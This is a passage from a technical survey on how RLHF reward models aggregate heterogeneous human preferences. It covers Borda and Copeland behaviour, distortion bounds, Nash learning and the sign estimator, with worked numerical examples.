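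Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. This includes people's identities and can include the instructions given to annotators. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the combined model. Training on both halves therefore produced a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody chose.

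### How a middling option wins

Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader.

| Summary | Utility for type A | Utility for type B | Utility for type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Short and long tie for the highest average utility. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the win rates are as follows.

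| Type | Medium beats short | Medium beats long | Short beats long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| B | 4.7% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| C | 73.1% | 73.1% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50% |

Medium narrowly beats each of the others, so it has the highest Borda score. If the developer samples all three equally often, the scores are 50.2% for medium and 49.9% each for short and long.

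The reason is the shape of the logistic curve. Replacing short with medium gives types A and C a gain of 1 each and type B a loss of 3, so the total falls by 1. But a gain of 1 moves a win rate 23.1 percentage points above 50%, and a loss of 3 moves it 45.3 points below. The loss is three times as large as each gain but has less than twice the effect on the win rate.

The best-fitting reward for medium is 0.013 higher than for short or long. With this gap, the reward model predicts all three pooled win rates exactly, so a developer who checked its predictions would find no errors. The data look as if they came from a population of identical people who barely care about length.

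The result also depends on how reliably people choose. Medium would win two thirds of its comparisons if everyone always chose the option they preferred, but if β were 0.5 for everyone, it would win only 47.6% and come last. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when choices are very noisy, win rates rise almost linearly with utility gaps, and averaging win rates across people gives nearly the same ranking as averaging utilities. Less consistent annotators can therefore give a ranking closer to the sum of utilities, though estimating it takes more labels.

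### Who wins depends on what the developer samples

The Borda score depends on D, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer shows annotators. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types and three responses.

| Response | Utility for type A | Utility for type B | Average | Win rate against z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57.5% |
| y | 1 | 9 | 5 | 52.0% |
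| z | 4 | 4 | 4 | (tie) |

In direct comparisons, y beats x 50.2% of the time. Suppose z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, and x and y share the rest equally. Then y has the highest Borda score. If z makes up 4%, x has the highest score, because it beats z more often than y does. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not change the result, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

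They also tested this on surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). They divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned towards neither party (7%), and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how many of its members gave it. With all answers sampled equally, C had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. D had the highest average reward, and was the Republicans' first preference and the third group's second. Moving 20% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

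This example was selected, and it is weak evidence about welfare because respondents were describing their own plans rather than choosing an outcome for everyone. The wider results suggest how often the problem might arise. Among 1,519 questions, a different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough to change the ranking. But in most questions the Borda ranking and the average reward agreed, perhaps because the groups gave similar answers.

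For language models, the sampled alternatives usually come from a model, which may phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of paraphrases can affect the rewards. In the example above, z could go from 2% of the sample to about 4% only because the model worded it in twice as many ways. They describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives a response less weight when many others are close to it. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards, but the developer has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses.

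### Why strong preferences count for less

*The Sign Estimator* derives the weight that pooled training gives to each person in one special case. Suppose each response has a list of numerical features, such as length and friendliness, and person i's utility is a weighted sum of them, with weights vᵢ. Let d be the list of feature differences between the two responses in a comparison. The minimum-loss condition for the pooled weights v̂ is then

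average of F(v̂·d) d = average of F(vᵢ·d) d

where the left side averages over pairs of responses and the right side over pairs and people. If the differences d follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard identity (Stein's lemma) says that the average of F(v·d) d is proportional to v times the average slope of F. The slope of the logistic curve where the win rate is p equals p(1 − p). So, *The Sign Estimator* concludes,

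v̂ is proportional to the average of wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and pᵢ is the probability that person i picks the first response in a pair. The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a choice between two options. It is 0.25 for someone who is evenly split and 0.0099 for someone who picks one side 99% of the time. The people with the strongest preferences therefore get the smallest weights.

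With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, the weights are as follows.

| Strength of preference v | Weight w | Contribution w × v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.392 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.399 |

*The Sign Estimator* overstates the effect when it says that, in the limit, the people who care most have no influence on training. Their weight does shrink to zero, but it multiplies a preference that grows just as fast, so their contribution levels off at about 0.4. Someone with a preference of strength 100 has about twice the influence of someone with a preference of strength 1.

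The simplest example has two responses, x and y, and no features. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from x relative to y and 30% lose 10. The average effect of x is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, but its win rate is 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.005% = 51.2%, so the reward model scores x higher than y by 0.05. If the minority lost 1,000 instead of 10, the average effect would fall to −299.3 and the win rate would still be 51.2%.

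Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a company trains an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money.

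Pooled training discounts strong preferences regardless of why a person's choices are consistent, but whether the discount is a mistake depends on the reason. The utilities above are in log-odds and, as with Dora in the previous section, someone with large log-odds may care a lot or may just answer carefully. If they just answer carefully, a plain average of log-odds would count them too much, and the discount partly corrects for this. If they really have more at stake, the discount introduces an error.

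### Training on majority votes

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label. This replaces every P(y, z) in the derivation with 1 or 0. If the developer samples all responses equally, the right-hand side of the minimum-loss condition then depends only on how many alternatives y beats by majority vote. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward model then ranks responses by this count, as a voting method called the Copeland rule does.

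The two rules can disagree even when the majority's favourite option has the highest total welfare. Suppose three of five people have utilities of 10, 1 and 0 for x, y and z, and the other two have utilities of 0, 2 and 1. In every comparison, each person chooses the option with the higher utility for them.

| Response | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Borda score (excluding ties with itself) | Majority contests won |
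|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 60%, 60% | 60% | 2 |
| y | 1.4 | 40%, 100% | 70% | 1 |
| z | 0.4 | 40%, 0% | 20% | 0 |

Most people put x first, and it has by far the highest average utility. But y has the highest Borda score, because everyone prefers it to z. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other option by majority. Here, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.31 for y, 0 for x and −1.24 for z, so the reward model predicts that y beats x 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The three people who prefer x could give it the highest Borda score by falsely claiming to like z more than y.

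Majority labels fix this example, but they discard even more information about how much people gain or lose. In the case where 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the pooled labels at least show that x wins by a narrow margin, while majority labels record a clear win. In the summary example, majority labels turn medium's 50.3% into two outright wins, and the fitted gap grows from 0.013 to whatever size the developer's penalty or stopping point allows. The final policy is then much more likely to produce medium summaries almost always.

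Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF often follows majorities without any such step. With the usual single label per pair, every recorded win rate is already 1 or 0, and a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice. But a single label records one person's opinion, which may not be the majority's. In a large population with the same mix of preferences as the group of five, if a different randomly chosen person labelled each pair, x would win both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. A reward model also generalises across similar pairs from many prompts, which restores something like the pooled win rates and therefore the Borda order.

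### When the reward model cannot score each response freely

The Borda theorem assumes that one response's score can change without affecting the others. Under that assumption, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward, because it also does at least as well against every other alternative. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, so this guarantee can fail.

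*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. We can adapt its construction to responses that vary in detail and friendliness. In this example, two thirds of people value both equally, and the other third dislike detail and don't care about friendliness.

| Response | Detail | Friendliness | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority |
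|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′, a revision of c | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose we add near-copies of a and b with 0.01 less detail, and each person labels every pair with no randomness. Two thirds of people prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c. The best fit to these three equal win rates spaces the scores of a, b and c evenly. Their amounts of detail (2, 1 and 0) are already evenly spaced, so the fit puts almost no weight on friendliness. The fitted reward is about 0.46 per unit of detail and 0.02 per unit of friendliness. It therefore ranks c′ slightly below c, even though everyone prefers c′.

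Ge and colleagues show that majority labels don't solve the problem, because with rewards of this form, any rule that uses only which option in each pair the majority prefers will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They construct a voting rule that avoids this by first ruling out every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference, but using it would take more than a simple change to the training loss.

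More flexible reward models do not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. In their explanation, disagreement between people penalises large score gaps, which in effect limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, the weights depend most on comparisons that point in a common direction or are between responses with very different features. The fitted model can therefore violate a unanimous preference for a small and unusual change. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum rewards respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons point equally in all directions and have the same length. This suggests developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to label.

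The direct loss in our example is tiny, since c and c′ differ by only 0.01 for each person. Large groups of annotators also seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the problem more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that setting, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get a higher reward.

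### The case for a compromise

Some people may want the Borda order for its own sake. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability, so it tends to select a compromise over a response that one group loves and another hates. The medium summary gives every reader a utility of 1, while the short and long summaries each give two of the three types of reader a utility of 0. If those levels are comparable between people, someone who gives priority to the worst off would also choose the medium summary. Critics usually object that such a rule rewards bland responses.

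Pooled training caps each person's contribution, however strong their preferences, and this can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In a sum of utilities, a small group of fanatics could outweigh everyone else if their preferences were strong enough.

The Borda order may match the order of average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does, apart from some unusual distributions, if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. This assumption is plausible when people disagree over small matters of taste. It fails in the Pell Grant case, where almost everyone is nearly indifferent and a few people care a great deal. As we saw earlier, someone who knows only people's rankings can use the Borda rule as a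 best guess about total welfare.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) interpret pooled training differently in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, that annotators always answer the same question the same way, and that everyone labels the same mix of questions. If the model then faces that mix in use and picks each response with the probability that its reward model predicts, its average effect on each person is the same as if a randomly chosen person made all the decisions. This is fair in the sense that everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. But the result depends on the model choosing at random with those probabilities. Developers usually train the policy to favour high-scoring responses much more heavily, so a response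 that scores only slightly higher can be chosen almost every time.

The defence from compromise is weakest when there are only two options, because there is no middle option to find and the Borda rule picks whichever wins more comparisons. In the example where 30% of people lost 10, it chose x, which was not a compromise. With more options, a developer also has to decide which alternatives the compromise should be between. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine people's rewards as a policy question, and the choice of D is one too. In standard training, D depends on which responses a model happened to generate, so a new model could lead to a different compromise for the same people.

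## How much average welfare comparison data can secure

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can give a higher score to a response that lowers average utility. Sometimes no method could avoid this with the same data, because the data do not determine which response has the higher average utility.

Suppose people in two populations compare replies x and y. Each person answers once, anonymously, and follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

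| Population | Gain from x relative to y | Win rate of x | Average gain from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everyone | 50% | 0 |
| Divided | +1 for 67.6% of people, −4 for 32.4% | 50% | −0.62 |

In the divided population, majority members pick x 73.1% of the time and minority members pick it 1.8% of the time, for an overall average of 50%. The labels from either population look like fair coin tosses, however many people answer.

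A small change makes the correct choice differ between the populations. If the majority in the divided population grows to 70%, x wins 51.7% of comparisons, but y is still the better reply because people lose 0.5 from x on average. In a population where everyone gained 0.07 from x, x would also win 51.7% of comparisons, and it would be the better reply. No method can choose correctly in both populations, because it would receive the same data from each.

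Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With at least two options and two types of user, no method can always learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous curve links rewards to choices. Halpern and colleagues identify one exception, a straight line.

### Why a single anonymous answer is not enough

If each unit of gain raised a person's chance of picking x by the same number of percentage points, we could calculate the average gain from x's win rate. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe an older voting model that works this way. Each person votes for one option, with a probability equal to their utility for it, so an option's share of the votes estimates its average utility. But the logistic curve flattens as gains and losses grow, so a loss of 4 changes the chance of picking x only about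 twice as much as a gain of 1.

The curve would not be a problem if we could see each person's win rate. We could ask everyone the same question many times, convert each win rate to log-odds, and average the results. With one anonymous answer per person, we can average only the choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that such data cannot separate lasting disagreement between people from momentary indecision within each person.

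In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many repeated answers would be enough. If β is known and the same for everyone, the number needed from each person on each task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility we want to detect. But people rarely give many answers. In January 2024, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

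The result also depends on knowing β. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that even unlimited choices do not identify people's average preferences when β is unknown. If some people answer more carefully than others, repeated questions give only the average of their log-odds, which can rank the replies differently than their average utility does.

### Measuring the worst case

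Some methods may reliably find a fairly good response, even if none can always find the best one. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case for that method. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 4 means it may deliver as little as a quarter of it.

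The original work concerned elections in which people rank m options without any randomness. Even under the common assumption that each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, any rule that picks one winner from the rankings has a distortion that grows at least in proportion to m². Choosing the option with the most first places achieves this rate. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the people, and each of them gets a utility of at least 1/m from it, so its average utility is at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten options.

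The Borda rule does worse, with infinite distortion. Suppose half the people rank four options a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, b, c, a. The Borda winner is b, which everyone ranks second. If each person cares only about their favourite, b gives everyone zero utility, while a and d each have an average utility of ½.

Gölz and colleagues apply distortion to reward learning. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. The randomness in people's choices carries some information about how much they care, so distortion no longer has to grow with the number of options. But it cannot fall to 1 either. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

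(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. This is about 2.5 at β = 5.

Their proof builds a population in which every comparison is evenly split. Here is an example with β = 5 and 100 options, one of them called a.

| Group | Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of every other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Everyone (average) | 100% | 0.199 | 0.080 |

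Option a beats any other option 99.3% of the time with the minority and 37.8% of the time with the majority, or 50% overall. Each person is indifferent among the other options, so those also split evenly against each other, and the data don't distinguish a from the rest. Any method must choose at least one of the 100 options with probability 1% or less, and a might be that option. The method then gives an average utility of about 0.081, while choosing a would give 2.4 times as much. If we add options, weaken the majority's preference and shrink the minority, the ratio approaches 2.53.

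If people make two or more comparisons each, a method could in principle detect a from patterns in each person's answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit still applies to any method that rarely selects an option that loses a majority vote against every other option. Most voting rules that theorists recommend have this property.

### Bounding the curve with straight lines

To show that a method can reach this limit, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve between two straight lines. Let F be the logistic curve, and let d be the difference in utility between two options, from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest at zero and then flattens, so F(βd) − ½ is at most (β/4)d, the tangent line at zero. It is at least (F(β) − ½)d, the line that joins its values at d = 0 and d = 1. With β = 5, the slopes are 1.25 and 0.493.

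For a person with utilities u(x) and u(y), it follows that

F(5[u(x) − u(y)]) − ½ ≤ 1.25u(x) − 0.493u(y)

If the person prefers x, the steeper line gives an upper limit of 1.25[u(x) − u(y)]. Changing the coefficient of u(y) from 1.25 to 0.493 can only raise this limit, since u(y) is not negative. If the person prefers y, the left side is negative and the shallower line gives an upper limit of 0.493[u(x) − u(y)]. Changing the coefficient of u(x) from 0.493 to 1.25 can only raise this limit too.

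The right side is a weighted sum of two utilities, so we can average the inequality over the population. The win rate of x over y, minus ½, is therefore at most 1.25 times the average utility of x minus 0.493 times the average utility of y. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, this upper bound cannot be negative. The average utility of y is then at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times that of x, the same number as in the lower limit.

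So if one response wins at least half of its comparisons with each of the others, choosing it guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable average utility, but there may be no such response.

### Nash learning

Suppose 30% of people rank three responses x, y, z, 40% rank them y, z, x, and 30% rank them z, x, y. Then x beats y with 60% of the votes, y beats z with 70%, and z beats x with 70%. Whichever response we choose, there is another that most people prefer to it.

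We can avoid this problem by choosing at random. If we choose x 40% of the time, y 40% of the time and z 20% of the time, our choice wins exactly half of its comparisons with each of the three responses. Against x, for example, it ties 40% of the time, loses on balance when it is y and wins on balance when it is z:

0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 50%

Social choice theorists call this kind of random choice a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it. A maximal lottery always exists. It is the best random strategy in a game where two players each pick a response, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's response to the other's. Because the rules are the same for both players, this strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least half against any opponent. If one response beats all the others, the maximal lottery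 chooses it.

Nash learning from human feedback, a method proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues, trains a language model to play this game. The method uses a preference model, which predicts how often people would prefer one response to another, and never gives each response a single score. The policy being trained generates one response and an opponent generates another, and the policy's payoff is the predicted probability that people prefer its response. The opponents come from versions of the same policy, so the policy improves by playing against itself. As in RLHF, the developers also penalise both players for moving away from the reference model. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy.

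Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, by the argument with the two lines. The inequality holds for random choices as well as single responses, and the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility.

The next table compares Nash learning with RLHF when the policy may move any distance from the reference model. The formulas of Gölz and colleagues do not determine RLHF's exact distortion, so the RLHF column gives lower and upper limits calculated from them.

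| β | How often a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

RLHF's upper limit is the square of Nash learning's. In this setting, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda score, and we know only that this response does well against the average alternative in the sample. The limit is squared because we have to use the inequality twice, first to compare this response with the average alternative and then to compare the average alternative with the best response.

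All the guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then show less about how much they prefer one option to another.

Nash learning can still choose the wrong response, although the guarantee limits the size of the mistake. In the earlier example with summaries of three lengths, the medium summary narrowly beat each of the others, so Nash learning would also choose it. Its average utility is 1, compared with 1.33 for the short and long summaries.

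### When the model must stay close to its reference

RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. The following example adapts a construction by Gölz and colleagues, with β = 5.

| Response | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | (tie) |

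In a direct comparison, a beats b 71% of the time. But suppose 99% of the sampled responses are c, and a and b make up half a percent each. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. The majority chooses c over both nearly every time, so its preference for a over b barely affects the data. The minority's preference for b has a larger effect, so b gets a higher reward than a.

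This matters only if the policy cannot choose c, which has the highest reward. Suppose the reference model almost never produces c, and the limit on how far the policy may move from that model keeps c rare. Training then shifts the policy from a to b, which has less than a sixth of a's average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee, measured against the best policy within the same distance of the reference model. In this example, it would mainly compare a with b and choose a.

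The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces, which could happen if a developer reused comparisons of another model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They also show that its distortion has no upper limit if some pairs of responses are compared more often than independent sampling would produce. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to its votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

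### How pessimistic the worst case is

A distortion of 2.5 applies to a population constructed to be as difficult as possible, and methods can do much better when people largely agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a guarantee that improves with agreement. Suppose the best single policy for a group gives its members an average utility of 0.80, and they would average 0.85 if each person got their own favourite response. The difference of 0.05 measures how much they disagree. With β = 5 and enough data, the loss compared with the best single policy is at most 1.53 times this difference, or about 0.08. The method therefore achieves at least 90% of the best single policy's average utility, whereas the general guarantee is 39%.

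Nash learning can also be extended to systems that have some information about their users. The extended method learns one policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to, such as people who want short answers or people with medical training. It achieves the optimal distortion limit within every group at once, even if the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person.

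The test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings for measuring the results. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with the method being tested and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Both are far below the theoretical worst case, but a choice between coffees is unlikely to involve a minority with much more at stake than everyone else. The calculation also treats a rating point as worth the same to every coffee drinker.

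### What the scale from 0 to 1 assumes

The welfare guarantees in the distortion results depend on both comparisons and the assumption that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons cannot reveal that scale.

The ratio between two averages depends on where we put zero. In the example with 100 options, the averages were 0.199 for a and 0.080 for the others, a ratio of about 2.5. Adding 1 to every utility would not change anyone's choices or the difference between the averages, but the ratio would fall to 1.11.

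We could define zero as each person's worst option, so that distortion compares gains over a situation in which everyone gets the response they like least. This measure is coherent, but it depends on the list of options. Suppose we add a response that everyone finds 1 unit worse than their current worst option. Each original option's utility rises by 1, so the ratio between the averages improves sharply, to 1.11. But the largest gap between any two options doubles. To fit everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 again, we have to halve them and double β to 10, which weakens the guarantee by raising its limit from 2.5 to 5.

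The guarantee also depends on the strongest preference that anyone might have, because if each person's utilities can differ by at most 1, nobody's log-odds can exceed β. In an earlier example, 70% of people gained 1 from x and 30% lost 1,000, measured in log-odds. To fit this population on the scale, we need β = 1,000, and the guaranteed distortion is then 500. Nash learning would choose x, which wins 51.2% of comparisons. If we set the utility of each person's worse reply to 0, the average utility of y is 429 times that of x. This ratio is within the guarantee, so the guarantee is of little use to the people who lose 1,000.

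Using the same β for everyone also assumes a common unit. If Dora's log-odds are large only because she answers carefully, the guarantee treats her as having more at stake than she does.

Range normalisation, which would put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, is an ethical choice. It would also leave people with different values of β, which the theorem does not allow. The two-line argument still works if we use the steepest upper line and the shallowest lower line in the population, but the guarantee is weaker. If β ranges from 1 to 5, the limit becomes 1.25/0.231 = 5.4.

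Gölz and colleagues note that their assumption is weaker than the usual ones in research on distortion, such as the requirement that each person's utilities add up to 1. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, without any limit on how much one person can gain or lose, a single comparison per person cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best average utility.

### When majorities follow the average

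*The Sign Estimator* makes an assumption about how people disagree, and under that assumption comparisons do reveal the ranking by average utility.

The assumption is that disagreement is symmetric around the average. Suppose people gain 1 on average from getting x instead of y. Then for every person who gains 4, there must be another who loses 2, since these are 3 above and 3 below the average. Under this condition, x wins more than half of its comparisons with y exactly when x has the higher average utility.

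If the average gain is zero, we can pair each person who gains some amount from x with a person who loses the same amount. Their chances of picking x add up to 1, so the overall win rate is 50%. Raising everyone's gain by the same amount makes each person more likely to pick x, so the win rate rises above 50%, and lowering everyone's gain has the opposite effect. This proof works for any increasing curve that treats gains and losses symmetrically, including the normal curve, so we don't need to know which of these curves is correct.

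Ordinary reward models can still get the ranking wrong under this assumption. For example, suppose responses differ in detail and friendliness. Half the population gives detail a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1, and the other half gives them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for friendliness, but pooled training discounts the first half's stronger preferences. If differences in the two features are independent and standard normal, the fitted model gives friendliness about 0.23 times as much weight as detail, so it will sometimes choose a friendlier response over a more detailed one that has higher average utility.

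The sign estimator avoids this by changing the training loss. Standard training rewards the model for predicting the right probabilities, so the size of each score gap matters. The sign estimator chooses scores that put the preferred response first in as many comparisons as possible, whatever the size of the gap. It doesn't need several labels for each pair, because a reward model can learn majority preferences from similar pairs. The number of correctly ordered pairs is hard to optimise directly, so in practice the method uses a smooth approximation. Because the method learns an order, the sizes of its score gaps don't measure differences in average utility.

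The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely each person would be to prefer one response over another, using 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a list of feature weights to each simulated person and treated the average of these lists as the truth.

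| Measure | Standard RLHF | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the learned and true average weights | 63.24° | 41.55° |
| Pairs ranked differently from true average utility | 11.6% | 8.2% |

An angle of 0° would mean that the learned weights had the right relative sizes, and 90° would mean that they were unrelated to the true weights. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can help even when the assumption is only roughly true. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, the errors rose to 18.2% for RLHF and 11.2% for the sign estimator. But the test counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, so it doesn't show how much utility is lost through the remaining mistakes. The "true" utilities also come from a language model's predicted choice probabilities, so the test again treats equal log-odds as equal welfare.

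The method fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Suppose each member of the majority gains 1 from x and each member of the minority loses more than 1.

| Loss to each member of the minority | x wins most comparisons if the majority exceeds | x has the higher average if the majority exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 80% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 68.4% | 99.9% |

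When the majority is between the two thresholds, the sign estimator chooses x even though y has the higher average utility. If each member of the minority loses 10, this happens for any majority between 68.4% and 90.9%. Standard RLHF and Nash learning make the same mistake, because with only two options they also choose the one that wins more comparisons.

Symmetry is more plausible for matters of taste, such as a reply's length or formality. Some people may like an extra paragraph about as much as others dislike it. Symmetry is much less plausible for safety warnings. In the headache example, Carla could lose her health if the assistant leaves out the warning signs, and nobody would gain nearly as much from a shorter reply.

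The comparisons can sometimes show that symmetry is false. Under symmetry, majorities follow the ranking by average utility, so they cannot prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. If such a cycle appears too clearly to be chance, symmetry must be false. With only two replies there can be no cycle, and the labels cannot distinguish the symmetric, indifferent population from the asymmetric, divided one.

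## Feedback that records strength of preference

An indifferent population and a divided one can produce the same labels when each person answers one question anonymously. Developers can often tell them apart by collecting a little more data, such as a second answer from each person, the time an answer took, or a rating of how much better one reply is. Each method still needs an assumption that puts different people's preferences in the same unit.

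### More answers from each person

Suppose a developer has concise, medium and detailed replies to many similar questions. In an indifferent population, nobody cares about length, so everyone picks at random. In a split population, half the people gain 4 logistic units from each step towards more detail, and the other half lose 4.

| What the developer records | Indifferent population | Split population |
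|---|---|---|
| Share who pick detailed over medium | 50% | 50% |
| Share who make the same choice on two such pairs | 50% | 96.5% |
| Share who pick medium from all three | 33.3% | 1.8% |

Every comparison of two replies is 50–50 in both populations, because the two halves of the split population cancel out. But someone in the split population who picks the longer reply once will almost always pick it again, and hardly anyone there likes the medium reply best. The share picking the medium reply also depends on how strong the preferences are: it would be 24.5% if each step in length were worth 1 unit, and 11.7% if each were worth 2.

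Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply a theorem from econometrics that generalises the last row. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and that everyone chooses with the same sharpness. If enough people each choose once among three replies, their choices identify how the weights are distributed across the population. The replies must vary enough, including some that barely differ, and which replies people see must be unrelated to their preferences. The distribution of weights also can't have too many extreme values.

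They tested this on three types of simulated user, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Their method had to infer the types and train a model for each. For the opposite types, the best model ranked 58.4% of test pairs correctly after training on three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% after training on pairs. For the remaining type, pairs did slightly better (65.1% against 63.4%). Models trained with knowledge of the true types reached 71% to 77%, so estimating a distribution well is much harder than identifying it in principle.

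Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, get a similar result without features. They treat people's utilities as draws from a normal distribution in which someone who likes one reply may be more likely to like another. Comparisons of two replies cannot identify these correlations. If all replies have the same average utility, for instance, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three replies do identify the averages and correlations, once we set a zero and an overall scale.

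But multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would not change which of three replies that person likes best. The information about how much people's scales differ comes from the assumption of a normal distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues instead get it by assuming equal choice sharpness. If Dora answers more consistently than Emil only because she reads more carefully, their method will still assign her stronger preferences.

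### When one comparison is enough for an average

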